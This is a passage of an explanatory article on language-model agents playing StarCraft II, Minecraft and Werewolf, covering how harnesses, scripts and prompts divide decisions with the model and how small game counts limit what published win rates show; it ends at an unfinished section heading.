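# Language-model agents in StarCraft II, Minecraft and Werewolf: what their play shows about planning and social reasoning

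## The three games, the agents that play them, and how to judge a result

Since 2023 researchers have had large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, play complex games. Three have drawn particular attention: StarCraft II, in which two players build bases and armies and fight in real time; Minecraft, in which a player gathers, builds and explores in an open world; and Werewolf, a party game in which a few players lie and the rest try to catch them. Some researchers take the results as signs that these models can plan, follow a strategy or understand other people. How well a result supports this conclusion depends on how the researchers connected the model to the game and how they kept score.

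### How a language model comes to play a game

A language model is a neural network that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and it produces a reply by drawing from these probabilities repeatedly. The model only receives and returns text, so it cannot make a move in a game by itself. Nothing carries over from one exchange to the next unless someone includes the earlier exchange in the new input, which has a maximum length called the context window.

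Researchers therefore run the model in a loop. A program describes the situation to the model in words, the model replies with an action, and the program carries out that action and describes what happened. A model running in such a loop is a language-model agent. The harness, which some researchers call "scaffolding", is everything around the model: the prompt with its standing instructions, the tools, the memory, the helper code and the rules for when to call the model.

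*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, offers a definition that fits games just as well. A harness consists of three procedures, $C$, $U$ and $T$. If $s$ is the state of the game and of the agent's records at the start of a round, $s'$ the state at its end, and $M$ the model, one round looks like this:

$$\text{text} = C(s), \qquad \text{action} = M(\text{text}), \qquad (\text{observation},\, s') = U(s, \text{action})$$

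$C$ selects the text that goes to the model. The model draws an action from its probabilities, so the same text may lead to different actions. $U$ carries out the action and produces an observation and the new state, and $T$ determines when to stop. Code does most of everything except choosing the action, although $U$ may also call the model, for instance to summarize a long history.

In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, for example, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) used a Google DeepMind model that writes a short program, such as one for walking to a place and mining all the iron nearby. A software library called Mineflayer runs the program in the game. The model then receives text with the player's position, health and inventory, or an error message, and writes the next program. The harness also gives each agent a workspace for code, web search, a chat channel and a memory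 that is partly shared with teammates.

Long games overflow the context window, so agents need a way to manage memory. The basic harness in *DiG-bench* (2026), a test of discovery in games, drops the oldest steps. *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives its Werewolf agents the fifteen latest messages, older messages that hand-written rules pick out as informative, such as a player revealing a role, and a summary of the rest written by the model. Some of the judgment about which remarks matter therefore comes from the rules rather than the model.

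The interface is the part of the harness that determines what the agent observes and which actions it can take. It may offer macro actions, which are broad orders like "build a barracks", or micro actions, which control single units and their exact placement. The harness also determines whether the game keeps running while the model thinks (a real-time clock) or pauses until the model acts (a turn-based clock).

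### StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers on a shared map. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with its own units and buildings. Workers gather minerals and vespene gas, which the player spends on buildings, soldiers and research. Some buildings unlock others, in an order called the tech tree. Units also take up supply, so the player must keep raising the supply limit, up to 200, to continue producing them. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings.

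Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) explain in *StarCraft II* why the game is hard for a machine. A "fog of war" hides whatever is out of sight of a player's own units, so players have to send scouts to learn the enemy's plans. A match lasts from a few minutes to an hour, and an early choice, such as which units to build, may show its consequences only when the armies meet. That delay is the reason for treating the game as a test of planning. *Learning to Play* (2026) separates long-term planning from lower-level battles and unit movements, and an agent can be good at one and poor at the other.

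At the faster of its two standard settings, StarCraft II updates 22.4 times a second, so a model that takes ten seconds to reply in real time misses 224 updates. Human players make roughly 30 to 300 actions a minute, and professionals often exceed 500 in bursts.

In most experiments, the opponent is the game's built-in AI, which follows scripted rules. It has ten difficulty levels, and the top three cheat by taking extra resources or seeing through the fog of war. Vinyals and colleagues called its strategies "fairly narrow and thus easily exploitable".

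### Minecraft

A Minecraft world is randomly generated and consists of blocks that a player can dig up, place and turn into tools. In survival mode the player starts with nothing, monsters attack, and a player who dies drops everything they carry. The tech tree starts with wood, which the player turns into planks and sticks, then a crafting table, then a wooden pickaxe that can break stone. A stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, which a furnace smelts into ingots for an iron pickaxe. Mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe or better. Making a diamond pickaxe usually takes a proficient human more than twenty minutes, or about 24,000 keyboard and mouse actions.

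Minecraft has no compulsory goal, but players traditionally finish it by defeating the Ender Dragon. The player builds an obsidian portal to a second dimension, the Nether, and collects rods there from creatures called blazes. The player then grinds the rods into powder and combines it with pearls dropped by Endermen, another kind of creature, to make Eyes of Ender, which fly toward a buried stronghold when thrown. In the stronghold, twelve eyes complete a portal to a third dimension, the End, where the dragon lives and ten crystals on tall pillars keep restoring its health. In Scientific American (2025), the computer scientist Jeff Clune called killing the dragon an even bigger target for AI than finding a diamond. A team of language-model agents reached that target in 2026.

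Minecraft tests planning because its steps depend on one another. A player who reaches the diamonds with a stone pickaxe has to go back and make an iron one, and a death can undo an hour's work. But the player faces no rival strategist, and other players have written down every recipe and the whole route many times. The difficulty lies more in carrying out a long, known sequence and recovering from accidents than in working out the sequence.

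### Werewolf

Dmitry Davidoff, a psychology student in Moscow, invented Werewolf, also called Mafia, in the 1980s. It is a social deduction game in which a hidden minority deceives the majority, who must identify them through discussion and votes. Xu and colleagues used a version for seven players with two werewolves, two plain villagers, a seer, a guard and a witch. Each night the werewolves pick a victim, the seer learns one player's role, and the guard protects one player. The witch has one antidote and one poison for the whole game. Each day the survivors discuss and then vote to remove a suspect.

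The village wins by eliminating every werewolf. In some versions the werewolves must kill all the villagers to win, while in others they only need to equal the other players in number. Versions also differ in their special roles and in whether a dead player's role becomes public, and these differences change each side's odds of winning.

Werewolf players do not know most of the others' roles, and the others may lie to them. To play well, they have to consider why somebody is making a claim, what that person could know, and who will believe it. This is why Xu and colleagues consider the game a good testbed for inferring intentions.

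### What earlier systems brought to the game

Other programs played StarCraft II and Minecraft well before language models did. The strongest learned by imitating people or by practising, in both cases far more than any human player could.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a network first trained to imitate human players on 971,000 recorded games. It then trained for 44 days by reinforcement learning, in which wins and losses adjust the network, against a league of almost 900 versions of the system. Imitation alone had put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked human players, and the league raised that to 99.8%. AlphaStar chose its own clicks and targets, under speed limits that a professional player approved.

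In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a network to play Minecraft by imitating online videos. To label the videos with keypresses, they paid people to play while recording their keys and mouse, then used the recordings to train a model that infers the keypresses behind a video. This model labelled about 70,000 hours of footage for the network to imitate. The network then trained by playing about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, more than twenty years of play. After this training, it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes, compared with 12% for human players with the same goal and time limit.

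*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, which used no human recordings. The system learns to predict the results of its actions and improves by practising inside its own predictions. Every copy the team trained found diamonds in Minecraft within 100 million steps, which is about 58 days of game time but took nine days to compute on one graphics processor. Meta trained Cicero, a comparable forerunner for the negotiation game Diplomacy, on records of human play.

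A language model, by contrast, has been trained on guides, forum posts and program code about these games before its first move, so it doesn't need years of practice to learn that iron comes before diamonds. Its success may therefore show only that it recalled the route to a diamond, which DreamerV3 had to discover. The controls differ too. Hafner and colleagues point out that Voyager, a language-model agent from 2023, obtained items at a similar depth in the tech tree, but through a scripting layer with ready-made high-level actions.

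### Planning and social reasoning as things one can test

Planning means choosing present steps for their later effects and revising them when they fail. Experiments can test both. If an agent chooses a step for its later effects, changing those effects should change its choice. For example, if a researcher altered Minecraft so that only a golden pickaxe could mine diamonds, an agent that planned and knew of the change would start looking for gold. When a step fails, the agent should change its next attempt to address the cause, rather than run the same broken program again.

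A correct sequence of moves is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. StarCraft players memorize build orders, which are fixed lists of what to construct first. Unless something unexpected happens, an agent that recites a good build order behaves just like one that has worked it out.

Social reasoning means working out what others know, believe and intend, and acting on it. An experimenter can check these parts separately here too, by privately asking a Werewolf agent who the werewolves are, comparing the answer with the true roles, and then seeing whether the agent's vote and speech fit that answer. A seer who has caught a werewolf knows something the others do not. If it announces this openly, some will suspect a trick, and the werewolves will have a reason to kill it that night. A seer that weighs these risks will choose when to make its announcement, and a werewolf posing as the seer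 will invent findings that fit what everyone has already heard. Fluent accusations are much weaker evidence of social reasoning, since a model can produce the usual phrases of suspicion without keeping track of who knows what.

### Questions to ask of a result

Judging a result requires knowing which decisions the model made and what advice its prompt gave. In TextStarCraft II, the model issues macro actions while scripts handle the micro actions, so a win there doesn't show whether the model can control a battle. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same model's win rate against level 5 of the built-in AI rose from 0% to 50% when a simple prompt was replaced with one that led the model through an overview, an analysis and a strategic plan. Part of the structure in that model's planning therefore came from the people who wrote the prompt.

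A reader who sees only an agent's win rate and the name of its model may credit the model for gains that came from other parts of the system. An ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see what it contributed, can show how well the agent plays without the model, and sometimes most of the performance remains. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) reports on an agent for a cooperative form of Battleship, built up layer by layer and measured over 54 games. A planning layer of ordinary code raised the win rate by 24.1 percentage points without calling the model. The layer that did call the model was used on only 4.3% of turns and had a small, uneven effect.

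A result also depends on how much the interface supplied. Mineflayer reports the exact blocks around a player, including those behind solid rock, which no human player can see. Even a trivial change of format can matter. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu and Shen (2026) trained a model on small web-page tasks under one harness, then reversed the order of the fields in each observation. The best action stayed the same in every case, but the model's success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. A score therefore measures a model and its harness together, and comparing two models under one harness may not settle which is better. In the board games of *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), one model led another by 58.3% to 33.3% under one harness and trailed it by 58.3% to 63.9% under a second. The uncertainty was large, and the experiment does not rule out that the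 harness helped both models equally.

A win rate also means little without knowing who the opponent was. Beating a scripted opponent shows only that the agent can beat that script, and StarCraft's scripts have known weaknesses. In Werewolf, copies of one model often fill all the seats, so the village may win because the werewolves lie badly. The opponent's behaviour can also change during an experiment. Xu and colleagues gave lessons from past games only to the village side, intending to keep the werewolves constant for comparison, but the werewolves' behaviour changed too. Two measures make win rates easier to interpret. The chance baseline is the win rate a side would have if every player chose at random under the same rules. Elo ratings are fitted to match results so that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the higher-rated one wins, but they hold only for the pool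 of players that produced them.

The number of runs is the easiest thing to check. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, GPT-4 won 12 of 20 games against level 5 and GPT-3.5 won 11. With 20 games, a score of 12 is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%, so these results can't distinguish the two models. Making several comparisons also increases the chance that one will look significant by luck. In a second experiment in the board-game study, one model did better under the same harness in all six pairs of matches in one game. If the harness made no difference, a result this lopsided in either direction would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶, about 3%. But the researchers had made four such comparisons, and after correction the figure is 12.5%. The dragon run of Faldor and colleagues was a single run, so it shows that the result is possible but, as they acknowledge, not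 how reliably it can be achieved.

The last question is whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar rules. The cleanest test is a game that was not part of the training, or a familiar game with its rules changed so that relying on memory leads to mistakes. Faldor and colleagues state that their model started with extensive knowledge of Minecraft and Mineflayer, and that the run did not test play in a game it had never seen. Unlike AlphaStar, a single general model can attempt StarCraft II, Minecraft and Werewolf without retraining. However, people have written about all three games at length, so success across them does not show how the model would play a game that nobody has written about.

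## Who decides what when a model plays StarCraft II

When a language-model agent wins a game of StarCraft II, part of the credit belongs to the model and part to the code that carries out its orders. The agent that Ma and colleagues built in 2023 is the best example for studying this division, because later work keeps returning to it. *TacticCraft* (2025), for instance, credits their environment, TextStarCraft II, with pioneering the use of language models in the game. The models they tested, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1, are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But the agent's division of work between model and code is still in use.

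### What the model sees and what it can order

TextStarCraft II connects the model to the game. One part turns the game state into text, and another turns the model's text into commands.

The text is a long inventory in six categories: resources and supply, the player's own units, the player's own buildings, work in progress, research, and visible enemy units and buildings. An example from the sixteenth minute of a game lists 47 workers, 3,005 minerals, 4,872 gas, eight void rays (flying warships) and, on the enemy side, 16 roaches and five hydralisks, which are ground troops of the Zerg race. The inventory gives no positions, so 16 roaches just outside the agent's base are listed the same way as 16 roaches in their own base. A model can work out from the text what to build, but not where to fight.

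The model replies with macro actions. *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists all 72 commands for the Protoss race. Nineteen produce units, 15 put up buildings and 26 start research. Of the other 12, four are for scouting, five use Chrono Boost, a Protoss ability that speeds up work in a building, and there is one each for attacking, retreating and doing nothing. The attack command doesn't specify a target or which units should go.

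Everything below that level is a matter for scripts, which Ma and colleagues wrote in Python. They choose the exact spot for each building and the enemy that each soldier shoots at. The resulting division looks like this:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What to build, train and research, and in what order | The model, from a fixed menu |
| When to scout, attack or retreat | The model |
| Where a building goes | Scripts |
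| Which enemy a unit shoots at | Scripts |
| What the model gets to read | Rules written in advance |
| What the model should consider before it decides | The people who wrote the prompt |

StarCraft programs separated broad commands from unit control before language models were used. *TStarBots* (2018) describes a two-tier bot in which "squad one attacks enemy base" is a macro action and sending unit 42 to a specific position is a micro action. With language models, speed is another reason for the split. *SwarmBrain* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that GPT-4 might need more than 20 seconds to write a long reply, which is far too slow for a fight. Its agent therefore uses a language model for strategy and a simple state machine, a set of fixed if-then reactions, for units under attack. *JEV-Star* (2026) keeps the split for its broad commands. Code first works out which of them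 are currently possible, the agent picks one, and local game code handles the placement. In a few projects, such as *LLM-PySC2* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024), the model also commands units in battle.

### Chain of Summarization, step by step

The harness exchanges information with the game about 55 times every ten seconds, which comes to roughly 7,000 exchanges in a game of 21 minutes. Asking the model for a decision each time would be slow and expensive. Ma and colleagues' answer is a procedure called Chain of Summarization, which handles the exchanges in batches of $K$:

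1. Code collects observations in a queue until it holds $K$ of them. At the start of the game it fills the queue with copies of the first observation.
2. Each observation $o$ goes through a single-frame summary, $\hat{o} = S_{SF}(o)$, which keeps the key information. A language model can do this, but the experiments mostly used hand-written rules because they are faster.
3. The $K$ short versions become one summary of the period, $\sigma = S_{MF}(\hat{o}_1, \dots, \hat{o}_K)$.
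4. The model reasons about the summary in writing, $\upsilon = CoT(\sigma)$. The prompt leads it through six stages: an overview, an analysis of the situation, a strategic plan, the opponent's strategy, suggestions and decisions.
5. Code extracts the actions from the model's answer, $(a_1, \dots, a_K) = Ex(\upsilon)$, by searching for text in a set pattern and matching it to the closest known command.
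6. The actions enter a second queue. The game takes one of them per step, and each step adds a new observation to the first queue.

The model produces the overview, the analysis and the decisions in response to a single long prompt, so one call covers steps 3 and 4. Batching cut the number of calls in a 21-minute game from about 7,000 to about 700.

That was still far from real time. Ma and colleagues put the length of such a game at about seven hours, which is probably too high, since they also assume 1.66 seconds per call, which would give less than 20 minutes. Li and colleagues later timed the same method with GPT-3.5 at 12.4 seconds per call, or nearly two and a half hours for 700 calls. At that speed the game, including the opponent, has to pause during each call. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 therefore played something closer to a turn-based game, without much of the time pressure that makes StarCraft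 hard for people. Only the small models that Ma and colleagues trained themselves, with delays of about a tenth of a second per step or less, could keep up with the running game.

### One decision from start to finish

In an invented but realistic example, the agent is playing Protoss and is six minutes into a game. It has two bases, 38 workers, six zealots (basic melee soldiers) and five stalkers (basic ranged soldiers). It holds 620 minerals and 240 gas and is using 60 of its 62 supply. Nine enemy roaches are in sight.

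The code gathers a batch of nearly identical inventories, removes the lines that read zero, and sends the rest with the prompt. The model writes its overview, noting that production is about to stop for lack of supply and that roaches cannot shoot at aircraft. It then orders a pylon, which raises the supply limit by eight; a stargate, which produces aircraft; a shield battery, which protects nearby units; a stalker; and a worker.

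The extractor finds the five phrases and puts them in the queue. A script chooses where to build the pylon and places the stargate near a working pylon, as the game requires. The stalker uses the last two units of supply, so the order for a worker fails until the new pylon is finished. If the roaches attack in the meantime, scripts choose the stalkers' targets, and the model gets no information about the battle until the next batch arrives with smaller numbers in it.

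The stargate order looks like planning in the sense used earlier, because the model spends resources on it now to have aircraft that can fight the roaches later. But the model may instead be repeating something it remembers from a strategy guide, and a single decision isn't enough to tell which.

In one game log that Ma and colleagues print, the model identified an enemy Roach Warren, the building that unlocks roaches, at the five-minute mark. It predicted an early attack and ordered defensive buildings. Ma and colleagues contrast this with a game in which AlphaStar failed to prepare for an air raid, and conclude that the language-model agent is better at anticipating threats. The inference about the roaches is sensible, but the prompt told the model to infer the enemy's strategy, and the comparison rests on scenes that the researchers picked. A firmer test would be to replay the same moment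 with a different enemy building in the text and check whether the model's orders change.

Other entries in the same logs look less like planning. In the game from the sixteenth minute, the agent had six bases and a seventh on the way, 49 workers, and thousands of unspent minerals and gas. The model called the economy stable and ordered another base. Li and colleagues later wrote a rule of thumb into their own prompt by which 49 workers justify four bases. In another game the model ordered research on Warp Gate, a faster way of producing units, when that research was already more than 80% complete. Facing an army of ground troops, it ordered research on Psionic Storm, which Ma and colleagues present as an example of adaptation. Only a unit called the high templar can cast that spell, and the agent rarely trained one in the 30 games whose armies Ma and colleagues analysed.

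The code also has some influence when the model's orders don't match the menu. The model wrote "expand base" and "build zealot", but the nearest entries on the Protoss menu are "build nexus" and "train zealot". The extractor has to match each order to a likely entry or drop it.

### The built-in opponents and the scores

StarCraft II's built-in AI has ten levels: Very Easy, Easy, Medium, Hard, Harder, Very Hard, Elite, Cheat Vision, Cheat Money and Cheat Insane. Most of the tests by Ma and colleagues use level 5, Harder. Above it are two levels that play by the normal rules and three that cheat. Programs without a language model had already beaten stronger levels. According to its full title, *TStarBots* defeated the cheating levels, and Ma and colleagues mention an earlier system that beat level 10.

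Papers use different names for the same difficulty levels. Shao and colleagues report that their SwarmBrain agent won all its games at Very Easy, Easy, Medium and "Medium Hard", and 76% at "Hard". Their "Hard" is thus the fifth level from the bottom, which Ma and colleagues call Harder. The two results still aren't directly comparable, because SwarmBrain played Zerg against Terran and the agent in TextStarCraft II played Protoss against Zerg.

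Each model played 20 games against level 5. The last column gives the range of true win rates that fit the result, and the next part explains how to calculate it.

| Model | Wins in 20 games | True win rates that fit (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12 | 39–78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11 | 34–74% |
| Gemini Pro | 5 | 11–47% |
| GLM-4 | 4 | 8–42% |
| Claude 2.1 | 3 | 5–36% |
| Qwen 7B, fine-tuned | 9 | 26–66% |
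| Qwen 1.8B, fine-tuned | 8 | 22–61% |
| ChatGLM3 6B, fine-tuned | 3 | 5–36% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 1 | 1–24% |

Ma and colleagues write that all the commercial models were capable of defeating level 5, by which they mean that each won at least once. Claude 2.1 lost 17 of its 20 games.

The fine-tuned models are small open models that the researchers trained further on logs of GPT-3.5's games. To save computing power, they left out the written reasoning, so the models learned to go straight from an inventory to a list of orders. The models mostly settled on one plan, mass-producing stalkers. The Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) still won eight games. GPT-3.5 won 11, but with so few games, the two may be equally strong. Beating level 5 in this environment evidently does not require varied strategy or explicit reasoning.

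The scripts do not win without sensible orders from the model. Llama 2 7B had the same scripts and training logs as Qwen 7B, but it won one game and Qwen won nine.

### What twenty games can show

Let $p$ be an agent's true win rate, the share of games it would win if it played forever under the same conditions. In $n$ games, the share it actually wins, $\hat{p}$, scatters around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The 95% interval consists of every $p$ for which the observed result lies within 1.96 standard deviations:

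$$|\hat{p} - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GPT-4 Turbo won 12 of 20 games, or 60%, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78% for its true win rate. If the true rate were 39%, the standard deviation of the observed rate would be 0.109, and 60% would be 1.93 standard deviations above the true rate, just within the cutoff of 1.96. A true rate of 35% is outside the interval because 60% would be 2.3 standard deviations above it. The score is therefore consistent with an agent that loses three games in five and with one that wins three in four.

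Large differences are unlikely to be due to chance. If GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 were equally strong, a gap of nine wins or more would turn up less than once in a hundred such experiments. The seven-win gap between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro would turn up by chance about once in twenty. That is weak evidence, because five commercial models make ten pairs, and one gap of this size among ten pairs is not surprising. Telling a true win rate of 60% from one of 55% with reasonable confidence would take about 1,500 games per model.

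The calculation assumes all the games took place under the same conditions. Ma and colleagues used two maps and three versions of StarCraft II, so the real uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

The researchers ran one larger experiment, with 100 games for each result, to see how the choice of training games affects a fine-tuned model. Training on all the logs gave 28 wins in 100, and training only on games that GPT-3.5 had won gave 48. Training on the quarter of those victories in which GPT-3.5 had used its supply most fully gave 54 wins, and training on the quarter with the poorest use gave 29. The intervals for 28 and 54 wins, 20–37% and 44–63%, do not overlap. The researchers' selection of examples therefore roughly doubled the win rate, although the step from 48 to 54 could be chance.

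### How much of the strategy stood in the prompt

The jump from 0% to 50% at level 5 after a change of prompt is one of the largest effects in the study. The weaker prompt asks for an overview, the stage of the game, both sides' strategies and the key information. The stronger one adds separate reports on units, economy and technology, asks for suggestions in four areas, and tells the model to choose its actions from the menu and avoid those that aren't feasible. It also advises Protoss players to keep an eye on Chrono Boost, which the model uses in two of the four sample decisions that Ma and colleagues print to illustrate the agent's reasoning.

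With the weaker prompt, GPT-3.5 won 87.5% of its games at level 1, 25% at level 3 and 12.5% at level 4. With the stronger one, it won every game up to level 3 and 84% at level 4. It could not reliably beat level 6 with either prompt. The first version of the paper reports no wins in 12 games at that level, and the revised version reports 8.33%, which would be one win in 12. Because the prompts differ in several ways, the experiment can't show which addition mattered.

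Li and colleagues took the same idea much further. They kept GPT-3.5 and the scripts and added expert knowledge to the prompt. The prompt describes two tactics, one based on zealots and stalkers for the first eight minutes and a later one based on carriers, which are large, expensive warships. It gives timings, such as six stargates by minute ten, and replaces many judgements with numerical rules: a second base once there are more than 16 workers, a third once there are more than 32, and no attack until the army takes up 110 supply and total supply reaches 190.

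With this prompt, GPT-3.5 won nine of 12 games at level 5, nine of 12 at level 6 and three of 12 at level 7, the highest level at which the built-in AI doesn't cheat. Even 12 games are enough to show an effect here. If the new prompt made no difference, a gap as large as the one at level 6, from no wins in 12 to nine in 12, would occur by chance about once in three thousand times.

According to the logs, the gain came from the model switching from the first tactic to carriers at around the four-minute mark, as the description of the tactics allowed. Li and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt and ran three games with each variant against level 6. Without the tactics, the model gathered plenty of gas but never used it to build carriers. Without the rules on priorities, it gathered too little gas to build them. Both variants lost. The table above assigns the decision about when to attack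 to the model, but in this agent that decision is largely written into the prompt. The model still has to read the inventory, compare it with the thresholds and pick the matching commands, but an ordinary program could do much of that.

Prompts can also shape strategy more crudely. Shao and colleagues tell their model "You are very aggressive", so any tendency to attack is at least partly a result of the prompt.

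### The knowledge test and the Gold-league claim

Ma and colleagues also tested the models' knowledge of StarCraft without having them play, by asking GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard about the game's basics, each race's special mechanics, typical strategies, build orders and ways to counter particular armies. Thirty players from the top two leagues, Master and Grandmaster, graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. The average scores, on charts that run from 0 to 7, were 4.77 for GPT-4, 4.42 for GPT-3.5, 3.91 for Claude 2 and 3.79 for Bard. Bard's Protoss build orders begin with a gateway and add a pylon later, which the game does not allow because a gateway needs a pylon to power it.

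The researchers think this knowledge is why the agents can play at all. That is plausible, though it leaves open whether the models recite memorized build orders or work them out. Knowledge alone doesn't determine the results either. The experts clearly preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, but the two models won almost the same number of games.

Ma and colleagues claim that their fine-tuned models matched human Gold-league players in live games, and that this shows a similar level of strategic skill. Gold is the third-lowest of the game's seven leagues. The evidence is four series of ten games in which the fine-tuned Qwen 1.8B played Protoss against people playing Zerg. It won five of ten games against one Gold player, won all ten against a beginner, and lost every game to a professional and a grandmaster.

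Five wins in ten games are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 24% to 76%, and one Gold player can't represent a whole league. A bigger problem for the claim is that the human had to find every building site, move every soldier and pick every target by hand while also running an economy, whereas scripts did all of that for the model. The even score therefore reflects the scripts' execution as well as the model's strategy. The model's strategy could have been much worse than the human's if the scripts were faster and more precise, or better if the scripts were clumsy. Ma and colleagues list the reliance on scripts as a limitation, but only because it may restrict the variety of strategies.

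The model in these matches was a small network trained to copy GPT-3.5's orders but not its analysis, so it did not reason in writing. It belonged to a group of models that mostly built stalkers. The careful reasoning in the published logs comes from a different agent, which was too slow to play a person in real time.

Others dropped these distinctions when they cited the result. In the first version of the paper, Ma and colleagues reported that experts considered the agents close to an average player with eight years of experience, which is an impression and not a match result. *SC-Phi2* (2024), a later project with a small fine-tuned model, reported that GPT-3.5 plays at a level comparable to a mid-range human, although GPT-3.5 had not played in any of the matches against people.

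Two experiments would test the claim about strategy directly. In one, Gold-league players would give orders through the same 72 commands and leave the rest to the same scripts, so that only the strategies differed. In the other, a fixed build order would replace the model, with the same scripts and opponents, and any games it won would show wins that don't depend on the model's decisions.

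## What the language model adds to a StarCraft II agent

In one published experiment, researchers came close to replacing the language model with a fixed list of orders. In others, they kept the model and removed scripts, or added training data, checks, forecasts and more calls to the model.

### Replaying recorded games

In *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, Wu and Hu (2026) built EpicStar, an agent that uses the Protoss commands of TextStarCraft II. They first had a rule-based program play 20 games against levels 6 and 7 of the built-in AI. They kept five of its victories and cut them into 4,592 records. They call these records "episodes", but each one covers a single moment and holds the time, the player's inventory and the action the program took.

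In a new game, EpicStar looks up these records at every step:

1. Code finds the records from exactly the same moment in the old games. With only five games in store, at most a handful can match.
2. It compares the current inventory with each record and counts the items that changed, $D_{item}$, and the values that changed, $D_{value}$.
3. It rescales both counts so that the closest record gets 0 and the most distant gets 1, and computes the score $0.5\,D_{item} + 0.5\,D_{value}$ from the rescaled counts.
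4. It keeps the three records with the lowest scores and takes the first action from them.

Suppose three records match the time, with counts of (2, 10), (6, 8) and (4, 20). Their scores are 0.08, 0.50 and 0.75, so the agent copies what the rule-based program did in the first record.

Wu and Hu's agent uses the language model through a "dynamic gating mechanism", which their published algorithm implements as two rules. First, once a set time has passed since the last call, code sends the model the current inventory and four earlier ones, and the model proposes a few "exploration" actions, which wait in a queue. Second, the agent uses one of these actions only when the retrieved record contains no action and enough time has passed since the last one. The model can therefore fill gaps in the replay but can't replace a copied action, even one that no longer suits the situation. To make the additions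 fit, the prompt includes a model-written description of the strategy behind the retrieved records, a step Wu and Hu call contextual fusion.

They then removed parts of the agent and played 40 games with each version, using GPT-4o-mini:

| Version of EpicStar | Wins at level 5 | Wins at level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Without exploration | 24 of 40 (60%) | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
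| Without the strategy description | 26 of 40 (65%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |

The algorithm calls the language model only in the exploration step, so an agent without that step apparently plays without any language model. Wu and Hu do not say this outright, however, and they describe the agent as relying on retrieved episodes "for reasoning". If it used no language model, fragments of five old games were enough to win 60% of the time at level 5. GPT-4 Turbo with Chain of Summarization also won 60% at that level, though on other maps and in fewer games.

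The model's contribution would then be three extra wins in 40 games at level 5 and five at level 6. At level 6, the 95% intervals for the win rate are 18–45% for the complete agent and 9–32% for the replay. If the model added nothing, a gap of at least five wins in either direction would still occur in about one in four such experiments. Across both levels, the complete agent won 39 of 80 games and the replay won 31, and chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in five. The model may well help against the harder opponent, but there are too few games to establish it.

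Wu and Hu conclude more confidently that both parts contribute and that their value grows with difficulty. They cite opponent styles against which the reduced agents won almost nothing at level 6. But the agent played each style only eight times per level, so the complete agent's 37.5% against one style is three wins, and its 12.5% against two others is one win each. The data better support their conclusion that a small bank of good games can replace much of the compute-intensive reasoning during play. EpicStar used about 75,000 tokens (word fragments) per game, compared with about 518,000 for Chain of Summarization. With GPT-3.5, they won 57.5% and 55% of their level 5 games, respectively.

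The EpicStar tables don't include the win rate on the test maps for the rule-based program that EpicStar copies, so readers can't tell whether EpicStar plays better than that program.

### Handing the details to the model

In LLM-PySC2, Li and colleagues made the opposite change, giving the model more than 100 text commands for Protoss, many of which need a map coordinate or a particular unit's ID number. GPT-4o-mini played whole games in three modes, 12 games at each level. In the easiest mode, one agent directs the economy and another the army through broad orders, and code handles the details. In the second, further agents move groups of units, choose targets and use special abilities. In the third, the army again follows broad orders, but a "Builder" agent has to choose the coordinates of every building.

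| Who handles the details | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100% | 100% | 92% | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| Model controls the units | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Model places the buildings | 75% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When code handles building placement and combat, the results resemble those from TextStarCraft II. This easiest mode won 11 of 12 games at level 3, but the model stopped winning at that level once it took over either job. Even with so few games, chance can't explain that difference. The Builder often chose dangerous or invalid sites, and the combat agents often gave wrong commands. No mode won at level 7.

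The harder modes also involve more agents, which coordinate by sending each other messages. Li and colleagues found that the messages contained errors and that the receiving agents tended to trust them, so some of the loss may come from poor coordination. But the models also did badly when tested on unit control alone. In one small combat task, the model controls three stalkers against three zealots. Stalkers have the longer range, so a player should keep backing away between shots. All six models tested lost every game, often because they left the stalkers standing still under attack.

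Results were better on other tasks. GPT-4o, GLM-4-Plus and the largest Llama 3.1 model won all 20 of their games in a task about intercepting an enemy airdrop, while GPT-4o-mini won none. But small changes to a task could sharply lower a model's success rate. GPT-3.5 completed a raid on enemy workers in 58% of games, but in only 5% when the researchers strengthened the enemy and 0% when they strengthened it again. The models sometimes mistook their own units for the enemy's, or confused coordinates on the small overview map with coordinates on the main screen. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, but the comparison between modes still shows how much the scripts contributed in that generation of agents.

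### Checking orders before they reach the game

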